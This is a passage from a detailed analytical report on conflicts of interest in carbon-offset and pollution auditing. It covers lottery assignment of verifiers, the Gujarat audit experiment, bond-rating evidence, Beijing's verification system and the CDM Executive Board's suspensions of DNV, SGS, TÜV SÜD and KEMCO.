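The first objection was that verifiers could not plan their work and the Board would not know who had staff free. Verra's *Building on Strengths, Addressing Challenges* makes a similar objection to Renoster's lottery. International standards require a verifier to do some planning with the client before accepting a job, and if the verifier then declines, Verra would have to assign the audit again. These delays need not be long. If each verifier has a 60% chance of accepting, the administrator needs 1.7 draws on average, and three refusals in a row happen about 6% of the time. The administrator could avoid most refusals by inviting bids first, as Isometric does.

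Assigning verifiers by lottery requires enough of them to draw from. An ICVCM review in 2025 found about 80 verifiers across 14 crediting programmes, but only 11 worked with five or more programmes. In the CDM, ten firms carried out about 99% of recent verifications. Where only one or two firms have the right expertise, random assignment changes little, at least until more firms enter the market.

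The panel's second worry, that the Board might hire a verifier with a hidden conflict, is easier to deal with. Isometric makes verifiers declare their interests when they apply to join its network and again for each project. The ICVCM's group wants registries to share these declarations, so that when one registry finds a conflict, the others can see it. A verifier can still lie about its interests, but that is also true when the client pays.

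Making verifiers legally liable for their errors remains difficult. The ICVCM's group recommended that verifiers bear a proportionate share of responsibility when their errors lead to severe over-issuance, which might include restitution. It also warned that a verifier's potential liability could far exceed its fee. If the wind farm's 80,000 credits sell for €10 each and the audit costs €20,000, the credits are worth 40 times the fee. A verifier may refuse work on those terms or charge much more for it. Before such a scheme began, lawmakers would have to decide how much of a loss each party bears.

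The fourth difficulty is that verifiers may dispute how the Board shares out the work. A lottery would prevent most of these disputes. Developers may still protest when they draw a strict verifier, but they already have an incentive to fight strict findings, and the scheme can require them to support their objections with evidence.

The fifth difficulty is fair administration, which would cost money, as would travel. Verra warns that an audit could cost twice as much if the assigned verifier has no local staff. Suppose the cost rises from €20,000 to €40,000. That adds €0.25 to the cost of each credit for the wind farm, but €10 for a village cookstove project that earns 2,000 credits, which could make the project too expensive to run. The administrator could draw only from firms with staff nearby, but that would shrink the pool again. Small projects in remote places would probably need a subsidy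 or a simpler audit.

The last difficulty, how to pay the verifiers, looks like the easiest to solve. Isometric collects fees from buyers and pays verifiers. Verra already charges developers at several stages and could collect an audit fee too.

### When every party gains from more credits

Giles and Coglianese go further than the reformers, arguing that overclaiming comes more from the structure of the market than from a few bad auditors. They made this case in July 2025 in a *Science* editorial, "Auditors can't save carbon offsets", and a longer supporting report. As part of their evidence, they examined 95 overcredited projects and found that many different verifiers had worked on them.

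In many markets, some party profits from exposing a false claim. One argument against letting developers choose and pay their verifiers is that nobody involved in an offset sale does. According to this argument, when false claims are approved, developers have more credits to sell, verifiers keep their clients, registries collect more fees and buyers get cheaper credits. The losers are the people affected by climate change, who are not party to the sale.

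For this reason, they don't expect registries to discipline verifiers properly. If Verra had issued 80% fewer credits in 2023 at the same fees, it would have lost about $18 million of its roughly $29 million in revenue. Developers can also take their projects to registries with more generous rules. Ostfeld cites a study of forest projects in which the same project could earn up to 14 times as many credits under one calculation method as under another. Registries also may not be neutral when they write these rules. Ostfeld notes that a former chief executive of C-Quest Capital, a project developer, was on Verra's board when Verra approved a cookstove method that C-Quest had helped create.

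Giles also argues that stricter oversight would fail even if registries wanted it to work. Some research suggests that 80% or more of credits don't represent real reductions. If so, an honest verifier would have to reject most of what its clients claimed, and nobody would hire it again. In the formula, it would lose its whole business by being honest, just as it would by being expelled, so leniency would be more profitable unless detection were certain.

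This argument assumes that other verifiers stay lenient. If a registry made them all strict at once, developers would have no lenient alternative, and a strict verifier would lose much less business. But the registry would have to accept a large fall in revenue, and developers could still leave for another registry. A government whose approval every developer needs could enforce strictness more easily.

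Giles and Coglianese don't offer a replacement. Giles says that offsets need a significant redesign, and that serious work on one can't start until the main companies and registries admit there is a problem. Until then, her advice is "buyer beware". Benedict Probst, who leads a climate research group at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, told Mongabay that the market should first exclude types of project that clearly don't work, and then deal with calculation methods, auditing and whether the carbon stays stored. He also wants companies to change their own businesses instead of buying credits while they go on burning fossil fuels. On this view, climate policy would rely more on directly measurable emission cuts and less on audits.

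None of this rules out assigning auditors by lottery or having someone else pay them. Most of the evidence that Giles and Coglianese cite concerns auditors whom the audited firm chose and paid, so it can't show that assigned auditors would fail as well. Their stronger reason for doubt is that an assigned auditor would still have to guess what would have happened to a forest without the project, though with less reason to guess in the developer's favour.

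### The industry's replies

Verra responded within a week. It pointed out that firms also pay for their own financial audits, food safety inspections and environmental certificates. It argued that the safeguards around the auditor matter more than who pays. It requires auditors to have international accreditation, its staff review every audit before it issues credits, and since 2024 it has scored verifiers on their accuracy and consistency. It also said that audit costs vary too much to standardise, so the parties closest to a project have to negotiate them.

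The website REDD-Monitor published the authors' rejoinder to Verra in *Caveat emptor*. They called the comparison with other industries a "feeble defense", because a conflict of interest doesn't disappear when it is common. They added that offsets are unusually prone to bias and that Verra's fees give it a reason to be lenient with verifiers. They also claimed that Verra had not disputed their central point. In fact, Verra had rejected the idea that an auditor can't be independent of the developer that hires it, though it gave little evidence that its safeguards outweigh the incentive. Verra said that its staff frequently find problems in the audits they review, which suggests that this review is useful but also that verifiers often let problems through.

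The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), which represents the verifiers, offered a different defence, saying that verifiers only assess whether a project follows the registry's rules and that the integrity of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". Verra, a registry, describes the auditor's job in a similar way. This is a reasonable description of what verifiers can do, but buyers have heard a stronger claim. Giles and Coglianese quote Verra as saying that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real". If verifiers vouch only for compliance with the rules, buyers have to trust the registry for the rest, and Verra earns money from each credit.

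Limiting verifiers to checking projects against the rules doesn't remove the bias either, because a verifier of a forest project still has to decide whether the developer's forecast of deforestation is reasonable. According to Giles and Coglianese, the IAVVB acknowledged "subjective bias" in verifiers' work and described the practical obstacles to fixing it as "unresolved". The IAVVB also accused Giles and Coglianese of selecting their 95 projects unfairly, and they answered that they had never presented those projects as typical.

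## Whether payment by the client changes what verifiers report

Verra and its critics disagree about whether safeguards can outweigh the influence of the client's fee. From 2009 to 2011, Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat to test the effect of the payment arrangement. They changed who chose and paid the auditor at some plants, left other plants alone, and measured the pollution at both independently. They studied ordinary air and water pollution, not greenhouse gases, but theirs is the only study discussed here that both assigned the payment arrangement at random and checked the auditors' figures against independent measurements.

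### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the experiment. In response, the Gujarat High Court made highly polluting plants hire outside auditors, on top of the inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the Board.

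The court tried to limit the conflict of interest in Gujarat with rules that included much of what defenders of client payment ask for. Each audit team needed four members with set qualifications, and the Board had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, half of what California allows. If the Board found a report inaccurate, it could withdraw the auditor's certificate and cancel the auditor's reports on other plants.

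In practice, officials thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants and auditors told the researchers that they didn't trust the reports either. Industry asked the court to scrap the scheme because the Board never followed up on the reports. The experiment therefore tested client payment under strict but weakly enforced rules. Accreditation bodies in the EU ETS, by contrast, inspect every verifier each year, so the results are weaker evidence about client payment there.

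### Two systems side by side

The sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in Gujarat. Roughly nine in ten were textile factories. A random draw put 233 of the plants under a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
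| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

Independent engineering colleges did the back-checks. They held certificates for a different class of plant, so they didn't compete with the auditors for these clients. They measured the same pollutants at the same points as the auditor, typically ten days later. Auditors knew that the colleges would back-check one reading in five, but not which ones.

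In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor on how far its readings differed from the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

The researchers also needed true readings from plants under the old system. Near the end of the second year, they sent the colleges to a sample of those plants without warning the auditors. They did not pass the results to the Board or use them to set anyone's pay, so the auditors had no reason to change how they worked. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at 408 plants from both groups.

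Pollution varies from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading will differ from one taken ten days later. But ordinary variation should make the auditor's figure too high about as often as too low.

### What auditors reported and what the colleges found

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that paid their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' back-checks. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it.

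A cluster of readings just below a limit doesn't prove that anyone lied, because plants might have cleaned up just enough to pass, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants could already meet. But in either case, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

The colleges also found more chimneys with very low emissions than the auditors did. An auditor who had measured such low emissions would have no reason to report them as just within the legal limit. Most likely, some auditors took no sample and wrote down a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

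Under the old system, in which plants paid their auditors, the auditors reported about 85% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit, but only about 56% of back-checks were. The auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors at reformed plants still reported 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

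Missing reports might have distorted the comparison, because about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. If the dirtiest plants under the old system were the ones that didn't file, the reports would make that group look cleaner than it was. The researchers gave more weight to plants that resembled those that hadn't filed, and the results on false compliance barely changed.

### The same audit firms under both systems

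Better auditors joining the reform can't explain the result, though the reformed system's higher pay might have attracted them. Nine of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, as did 15 of 34 in the second. When the researchers compared each of these firms' readings under the two systems, those from reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Without this within-firm comparison, the difference was 15 points.

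The comparison also helps to separate bias from incompetence. A firm that doesn't know how to sample waste water will sample it badly at every plant. These firms found more violations at plants that hadn't hired them, so lack of skill was not the main reason they found so few at their clients' plants.

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported much more accurately once their incentives changed, so reform could reduce the bias in their reports. The reform also loosened the tie between auditor and plant, which should reduce both deliberate lying and the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his coauthors described. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

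The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it follows firms, not individual auditors, so a firm might have sent its best auditors to the plants where it expected back-checks, though that would still be a response to the reform. Second, the most demanding version uses fewer readings. It compares each audit reading with the back-check of the same pollutant at the same plant, and then compares each firm with itself. The estimated effect is still in the same direction, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in eight if the reform had done nothing.

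### Audits that cost more than their price

Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. The researchers estimated that a full audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the average price, an auditor that did all the work would have lost about 16,000 rupees on each audit.

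These prices are useful evidence of skipped work because they can be obtained without measuring any pollution. A regulator can compare the fees on verifiers' invoices with the cost of the visits and tests the rules require. A low fee doesn't prove a particular report is false, since a verifier might accept a loss to win a client, but it is hard to explain prices below cost across a whole market that way.

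The higher fee alone can't explain why auditors became more honest. The reform raised the average fee by about 21,000 rupees, but the extra travel, sampling and testing cost about 26,000. An average auditor who did the work properly was about 5,000 rupees worse off per audit than one who took a client's fee and measured nothing. Costs varied, so honest work paid better for some audit firms. But any audit firm could have taken the new fee of 45,000 rupees and still invented its readings. The back-checks and the hope of staying in the scheme probably discouraged this.

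### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who pays. The experiment had too few plants to test each part separately.

The researchers also expected some of the measures to have little effect on their own. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even if they might be back-checked. Payment from a central fund wouldn't stop plants from picking the most lenient firm. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its auditor.

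There is some evidence on how each part of the reform affected reporting. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average, which lets the researchers combine different pollutants.) Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling until then, probably because they were cleaning up. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, though the researchers did not assign it at random. Reformed plants also had higher reported pollution than the others from the start of the first year, before the bonus, so other parts of the reform must have mattered too.

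Another finding supports the defenders of client payment. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check their work there too. The fear of detection seems to have improved the reports even though those plants still chose and paid their auditors. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

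A separate paper by the same researchers, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's client-paid market. Some plants may have paid more because they wanted to know what they were emitting or wanted a report that officials would believe.

### Whether the plants polluted less

In the final survey, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30. Air pollution fell by only 0.05, which could be chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

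The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the estimated drop in average readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system also affected the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank from 0.21 to 0.11. They preferred the larger figure because the plants with extreme readings had a record of violations and their other samples were also high.

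The Board's penalties explain why the other plants did so little to cut pollution. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A truthful report therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of these penalties. Firms in a carbon market pay for every tonne they emit, so accurate verification should give moderate emitters a reason to cut emissions too.

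The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and its benefits at about $7,300 per plant. They describe these figures as far from definitive because the estimates depend on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does.

They are also cautious about applying their results elsewhere. The experiment covered one state for two years, and they warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors. The EU ETS also relies on a different kind of evidence. At the coal plant in the earlier example, a verifier works mainly from fuel records, which it can compare with the supplier's invoices. An auditor in Gujarat reported chimney readings that nobody else had taken. This probably made it easier to invent readings in Gujarat, although a lenient EU verifier can also ignore the invoices.

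### What Gujarat kept and what it left out

The Board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission because the court had created the audit scheme. The court gave its permission in 2015. J-PAL reports that since March of that year, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither plants nor officials choose the auditor. The fee is fixed in advance.

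Accounts differ on who pays the auditors. J-PAL reports that the plants do. A grant report on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes central payment for all audits. Both could be true if plants pay a fixed sum into a fund that pays the auditors. Either way, the plant no longer chooses its auditor or negotiates the price, so the auditor has much less reason to please it.

The Board did not introduce the on-site back-checks it had approved. In 2019, 3ie found that officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending academic experts to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the Board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the back-checks were held up by a lack of staff or money, or by resistance from existing auditors. Gujarat had therefore adopted the parts of the reform that stop a plant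 from punishing a strict auditor, but without the back-checks, which were the part most likely to catch a lazy or bribed one.

*Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, examined the environmental audits of 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six of the audits estimated the unit's total air pollution emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors hadn't converted the units of measurement for two gases. Auditors' readings also differed from those of the Board's inspections and continuous monitors. In every case, auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, although separate limits apply at night. The Board had not raised the missing emission totals or the noise readings with the auditors.

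These findings suggest that random assignment did not by itself produce careful audits. They don't show that random assignment failed to reduce bias, because the national audit office didn't compare the reports with audits from before 2015 or say whether the mismatches favoured the plants. Forgetting to convert a unit of measurement looks more like incompetence, or a lack of supervision, than a favour to a client. The 26 units also included power stations and refineries, which are very different from the textile factories in the experiment.

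The Board's own checks had not kept up with industry either. It analysed 19,567 pollution samples in 2007–08, when 9,251 permits were in force under the main pollution laws. By 2019–20 it was analysing 24,542 samples for 30,964 permits, so samples per permit had fallen from about 2.1 to 0.8. The state government had meanwhile abolished 223 of the Board's posts.

Other states showed interest but did not follow. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued a circular under which it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself, and plants with medium pollution potential that filed an audit would be exempt from routine inspections. But 3ie found in 2019 that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh had put any change into practice. Neither state had a system of outside auditors, and both still relied on plants to certify their own compliance.

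India has since made random assignment mandatory for every audit under its national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). However, the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's duties. It is unclear how a company can assign an audit if the auditor must be drawn at random.

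The ministry's rules ban auditors from having financial or family ties to the company, but *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (Mongabay India, 2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict that payment itself can create. They leave fees to later guidelines, which may not address that conflict either.

In March 2026, the government chose the National Productivity Council, a public body, to run the system. At the end of May, the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

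### Bond ratings and factory audits

Bond ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. In 1974, S&P began to charge issuers too.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's had not changed who paid it, so its ratings served as a benchmark for anything that affected bonds in general.

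The increase occurred only where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as on bonds that would bring in higher fees. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce this pattern. However, the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh while investors paid. In Gujarat the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with actual pollution, but the comparison with Moody's shows only that S&P became more generous.

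Duflo and colleagues cite a similar result from Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Who pays also seems to matter in audits of factory working conditions. Large brands often want their suppliers' factories audited, and either the brand or the factory may pay. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the brand did.

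The researchers did not decide who paid, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. Perhaps they were better run and had fewer violations to find. Statistical analysis can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. The study is therefore weaker evidence on payment than the Gujarat experiment, although it covers far more audits and comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays.

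It also found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before and when the team had less experience or training. The first result supports rules that make individual auditors leave a client after some years. The second suggests that a stricter payment system can't make up for a lack of skill.

### More competitors, more passes

Defenders of client payment expect competition to shorten delays and lower prices. Vehicle testing shows that competition can have other effects too. In New York, drivers choose and pay a private garage to test their cars for excess emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages.

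Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A driver whose car fails at the only garage in town has nowhere else to take it, but one with ten garages nearby can easily use another next time. The study isolates the effect of competition, but it can't show what would happen if someone else paid, because drivers paid at every garage.

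The researchers argue that the problem is worse when rules restrict prices, because garages that can't attract drivers with a cheaper test may offer an easier one. Similarly, fixing verifiers' fees might prevent cut-price audits, but if clients still choose their verifiers, it could also make leniency a more important way to compete.

Garages don't open at random, so areas with many of them may differ from areas with few. The study still gives reason to doubt that accrediting more verifiers will by itself improve verification. Duflo and colleagues also thought that auditors might behave better in a market with few competitors, though they noted that reporting had not stayed reliable without oversight even in very concentrated US markets.

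### Beijing's switch to client payment

The main result in the other direction comes from China's early carbon markets and concerns carbon dioxide itself. When Beijing's market began, the city government paid the verifiers and assigned them to companies and other organisations, including hospitals and universities. After three years it wanted to spend the money on other checks, so it made the organisations choose and pay their own verifiers for the 2015 emissions reports.

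Researchers compared the emissions that 403 organisations in Beijing reported with the figures their verifiers approved. The average gap was 17% in 2012, 4% in 2014 and 4% in 2015, after the switch to client payment. In the province of Hubei, where the government paid the verifiers in both years, the average gap among 63 companies was 6% in 2014 and 5% in 2015, a change that could be due to chance. On this measure, Beijing's switch had no visible effect.

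The researchers also looked at whether organisations changed verifiers to get a more lenient one. Switching could have helped, because one large verifier was about six percentage points stricter than the market leader after the researchers allowed for differences between clients. But organisations with unfavourable results were no more likely than others to change verifiers the next year. Fewer than a third changed in 2015, and those that did were not moving to more lenient or lower-quality firms.

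The gap probably fell early on because organisations were learning. The researchers read 1,612 verification reports and counted the mistakes verifiers had found. The average fell from 3.7 per organisation in 2012 to 1.9 in 2015, mainly because organisations were paying more attention and understood the rules better.

But Beijing changed its oversight in the same year it changed who paid. Three independent experts scored every verification report, and verifiers with low scores faced limits on future work. The city also paid a different verifier to revisit about a third of the organisations. Beijing's government found no manipulation in these back-checks. Clients could now drop a strict verifier, but the city had probably also become more likely to catch a lenient one. Neither Beijing's case nor Gujarat's can show the effect of payment alone, because in each place the authorities or researchers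 changed payment and oversight together.

The gap between reported and verified emissions is also a poor measure of honesty. It is zero whether a verifier confirms a correct report or approves a false one without looking. The Gujarat researchers had a separate measurement of pollution at each plant they back-checked. Beijing's back-checks were closer to such a measurement than the gap was, but they covered only a third of the organisations and a single year of client payment. Clients that had used the same verifier for years may not have tried switching yet, and verifiers may not have learned what clients would reward. From 2017, Beijing made organisations change verifiers every three years.

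Even so, Beijing's system combines client payment with strong oversight, which Gujarat's old system lacked. The researchers suggest that publicly funded back-checks cost much less than having the government hire every verifier. If a second visit costs as much as the first, back-checking a third of the organisations costs the city about a third as much as verifying them all. Gujarat instead saved money by assigning auditors at random and leaving out the back-checks.

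## Whether suspension disciplines verifiers

A back-check deters a verifier from being lenient only if the verifier loses something when it is caught. In most accreditation systems, the main penalty is suspension. The EU's accreditation bodies suspended only one verifier in 2024, too few to show whether the threat of suspension works. The CDM is a better test because its Executive Board suspended four verifiers between November 2008 and March 2010, including the three largest.

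The Board had already considered a suspension in 2007, when it recorded faults in the competence and quality control of three verifiers, according to the Taipei Times (2007). One of them had reportedly validated dozens of projects, and the findings against it were bad enough for the Board to discuss suspending it. The Board's chairman called the matter serious but said it did not require a suspension. Schneider and Mohr report that until November 2008 the Board did not name the verifiers it inspected, so developers could not avoid them.

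### Four suspensions in sixteen months

The Board inspected verifiers through spot-checks, in which a team of assessors visited the verifier's office and went through its files. It usually ordered one after finding a major problem in a project the verifier had approved. By mid-2010 it had ordered 11. Six of the inspected verifiers are known by name, and the Board suspended four and cleared the other two, the Japan Consulting Institute and TÜV Nord.

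| Verifier | Suspended | Reinstated | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV (Norway) | 28 November 2008 | 13 February 2009 | 11 weeks | Staff competence, internal audits, missing technical reviews |
| SGS (UK) | 11 September 2009 | 4 December 2009 | 12 weeks | Weak technical reviews, staffing, evidence of competence |
| TÜV SÜD (Germany) | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks | Approvals despite doubts about additionality, staff qualifications |
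| KEMCO (South Korea), 12 of 15 sectors | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks | Failure to adopt the Board's manual, staff qualifications |

The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* (2008) describes five failings. DNV assigned experts by broad sector without working out which technical skills each kind of project needed. It did not follow its own plan for internal audits, and its managers did not properly follow up on the faults found in them. In a sample of five projects, the assessors found gaps in the evidence that the named expert had contributed to the validation. DNV could not show that anyone had carried out a technical review of one validation, and an unqualified person had approved one verification. DNV replied that the rule on technical skills was unclear and that its own procedures did not require some of the missing records. None of the findings was that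 DNV had favoured a client.

The Board's suspicions about SGS began with inconsistent paperwork. It had received a request to let a project depart from its approved method, and the information in it did not match what the Board had received earlier with two requests for credits and a request to change the monitoring plan. According to the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* (2009), the mismatch raised concerns about the quality of SGS's verification, but the Board did not consider that it had affected the number of credits already issued. The assessors who visited SGS's office found six non-conformities:

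- SGS had no evidence of an independent technical review for changes to the monitoring plans of two projects, and its reviewers had missed inconsistencies in a project's reports.
- The technical reviewer was not catching what was missing from the audit teams' draft reports.
- SGS did not thoroughly follow its procedure for checking that it had the right staff for a job.
- It had too little evidence that staff were competent for their roles, and it approved them mainly because they had taken part in earlier audits, not because they had worked in the industry.
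- Its internal audits of lead assessors found shortcomings, but the reports did not show that SGS used them to improve.
- In some cases, it did not properly use its appraisals of assessors when it judged their competence.

SGS told the Board that it would finish its corrections by the end of October 2009. The Board suspended it anyway until assessors had confirmed the corrections on site. The Board lifted the suspension on 4 December, according to IISD (2009), a research institute that reports on UN environmental meetings.

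KEMCO, a South Korean energy agency, was a much smaller verifier. The CDM Executive Board refused to renew its accreditation and suspended it in 12 sectors, but let it keep working normally on energy supply, energy demand and chemicals. The Board's *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the Suspension* gives two reasons: KEMCO had not fully built the Board's validation and verification manual into its own system, despite many opportunities, and it let staff qualify on the basis of energy auditing alone.

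### The one finding about pressure

In TÜV SÜD's case, by contrast, the assessors noticed that it had withdrawn a number of projects. They investigated and concluded that it had given some of these projects a positive opinion despite having concerns about their additionality. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* states that this cast doubt on TÜV SÜD's ability to give a sound opinion "not influenced by undue pressure".

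The Board's other ground was that TÜV SÜD considered three months' work in a technical area enough to qualify someone. TÜV SÜD appealed, but an appeal panel found its objections unsubstantiated.

Only the approvals given despite doubts point directly to a conflict of interest, and the Board did not say who had applied the pressure. It may have come from clients or from TÜV SÜD's own managers, who had contracts to keep and deadlines to meet. The Board also did not publish the opinions concerned, so outsiders could not judge how serious the doubts had been.

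Assessors who check personnel files and review forms will mostly find missing records and missing reviews. A lenient judgement is much harder to spot if the auditor has documented it properly. TÜV SÜD's files contained evidence of its doubts, which a more careful verifier could have left out.

### Suspended, but still at work

The Board's terms for TÜV SÜD let it keep much of its business going:

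| TÜV SÜD could still | TÜV SÜD could not |
|---|---|
| Carry on validating and verifying under existing contracts | Publish new project design documents for comment |
| Answer questions about requests it had already submitted | Publish new monitoring reports |
| Respond when the Board reviewed those requests | Ask the Board to register a project or issue credits |
| Send documents that the Board had asked for in earlier reviews | Ask to renew a crediting period, change a monitoring plan or depart from a method |
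| | Notify the Board of changes to a project's design |

An audit team could therefore visit a wind farm, check its meter and write most of the report, then wait to submit it. The Board's terms for the other three verifiers were much the same. In Grist's *You can call a rip-offset a CDM project*, a DNV spokeswoman says the company lost no clients because of its suspension and expected to be back in business within weeks. When the Board suspended TÜV SÜD, the firm had confirmed 21% of all emission cuts verified to date. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* nevertheless expected no immediate effect on prices, because so many other credits were waiting for the Board's approval.

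A short suspension is a much weaker deterrent than expulsion. In the earlier example, a verifier with 40 clients stood to lose €1 million if expelled, so leniency was profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below 1.25%. If the verifier instead loses its profit of €200,000 a year for 12 weeks, the penalty is about €46,000, and leniency is profitable as long as the chance is below 27%. If half its work continues during the suspension, the threshold rises to 54%.

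These calculations leave out the cost of corrections, the damage to the verifier's reputation and the risk that a suspension becomes permanent. The Board gave TÜV SÜD and KEMCO six months to fix the problems or lose their accreditation. Even a 10% chance of expulsion would reduce the 27% to about 9%. But both returned within about four months, and a verifier that expects to return once it fixes its procedures has more reason to fix them after an inspection than to be strict beforehand.

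The Board also had to enforce its own restrictions. In *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension*, published by Carbon Market Watch, the campaign group CDM Watch complained that TÜV SÜD had put a Brazilian project called Plantar up for public comment in April 2010, when the Board had barred it from doing so. Campaigners weren't expecting the document and found it only days before the comment period closed. TÜV SÜD may have had an excuse, since the Board had already reviewed Plantar because an earlier comment period was too short, and a suspended verifier could still submit documents from a past review. Either way, the terms were vague enough that people could dispute what a suspended verifier was allowed to do.

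When the CDM Executive Board reinstated DNV, it planned to visit the firm within three months and examine five of its projects, chosen at random, according to the Board's *Forty-fifth Meeting Report* (2009). At the same meeting, the Board rejected five projects, all of which DNV had audited, according to River Resource Hub's *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*. DNV couldn't submit projects while suspended, so the rejections reflect its earlier work and don't show whether it had improved.

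The CDM Executive Board ordered a new spot-check of DNV in July 2010, according to its *Fifty-fifth Meeting Report* (2010). The minutes give no reason, but a second spot-check 17 months after reinstatement suggests that the Board still had concerns. At the same meeting, the Board reinstated TÜV SÜD and KEMCO and scheduled follow-up assessments of both.

### Whether the Board found fewer faults afterwards

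If suspension made verifiers more careful, the Board should have found less to correct in the projects they approved. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, measured this for WWF in 2009 and again in 2010. Schneider and Mohr based the second rating on 915 projects that 19 verifiers submitted for registration between April 2008 and March 2010 and that the Board decided on by the end of that period.

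A project scored 1.0 if the Board registered it automatically and −1.0 if the Board rejected it. If the Board queried a project but asked for no changes, it scored 0.9. Each round of corrections took off another 0.3, as did a full review, so a project that the Board reviewed and sent back once scored 0.3. Schneider and Mohr averaged each verifier's scores and converted the average into a grade from A to F. They graded only the five verifiers with at least 40 projects.

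| Outcome of projects that verifiers had approved | 2009 rating | 2010 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Registered automatically | 41% | 36% |
| Needed corrections first | 51% | 57% |
| Rejected | 6% | 7% |

Comparing the two ratings understates the change because the periods they cover overlap. The 2009 rating covered April 2007 to March 2009, so both include the year from April 2008 to March 2009. If each year had about the same number of projects, a five-point fall in the two-year average means that the rate of automatic registration fell by about ten percentage points between the year before the overlap and the year after it.

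DNV provides the best test, because the new rating replaced a year from before its suspension with a year from after its return. Its score fell, though its grade rose from F to E+ because the suspension had brought an automatic F in 2009. SGS's score rose, but most of the year added to its rating came before its suspension ended. The Board suspended TÜV SÜD five days before the rating period closed, so its lower score can't measure that suspension's effect.

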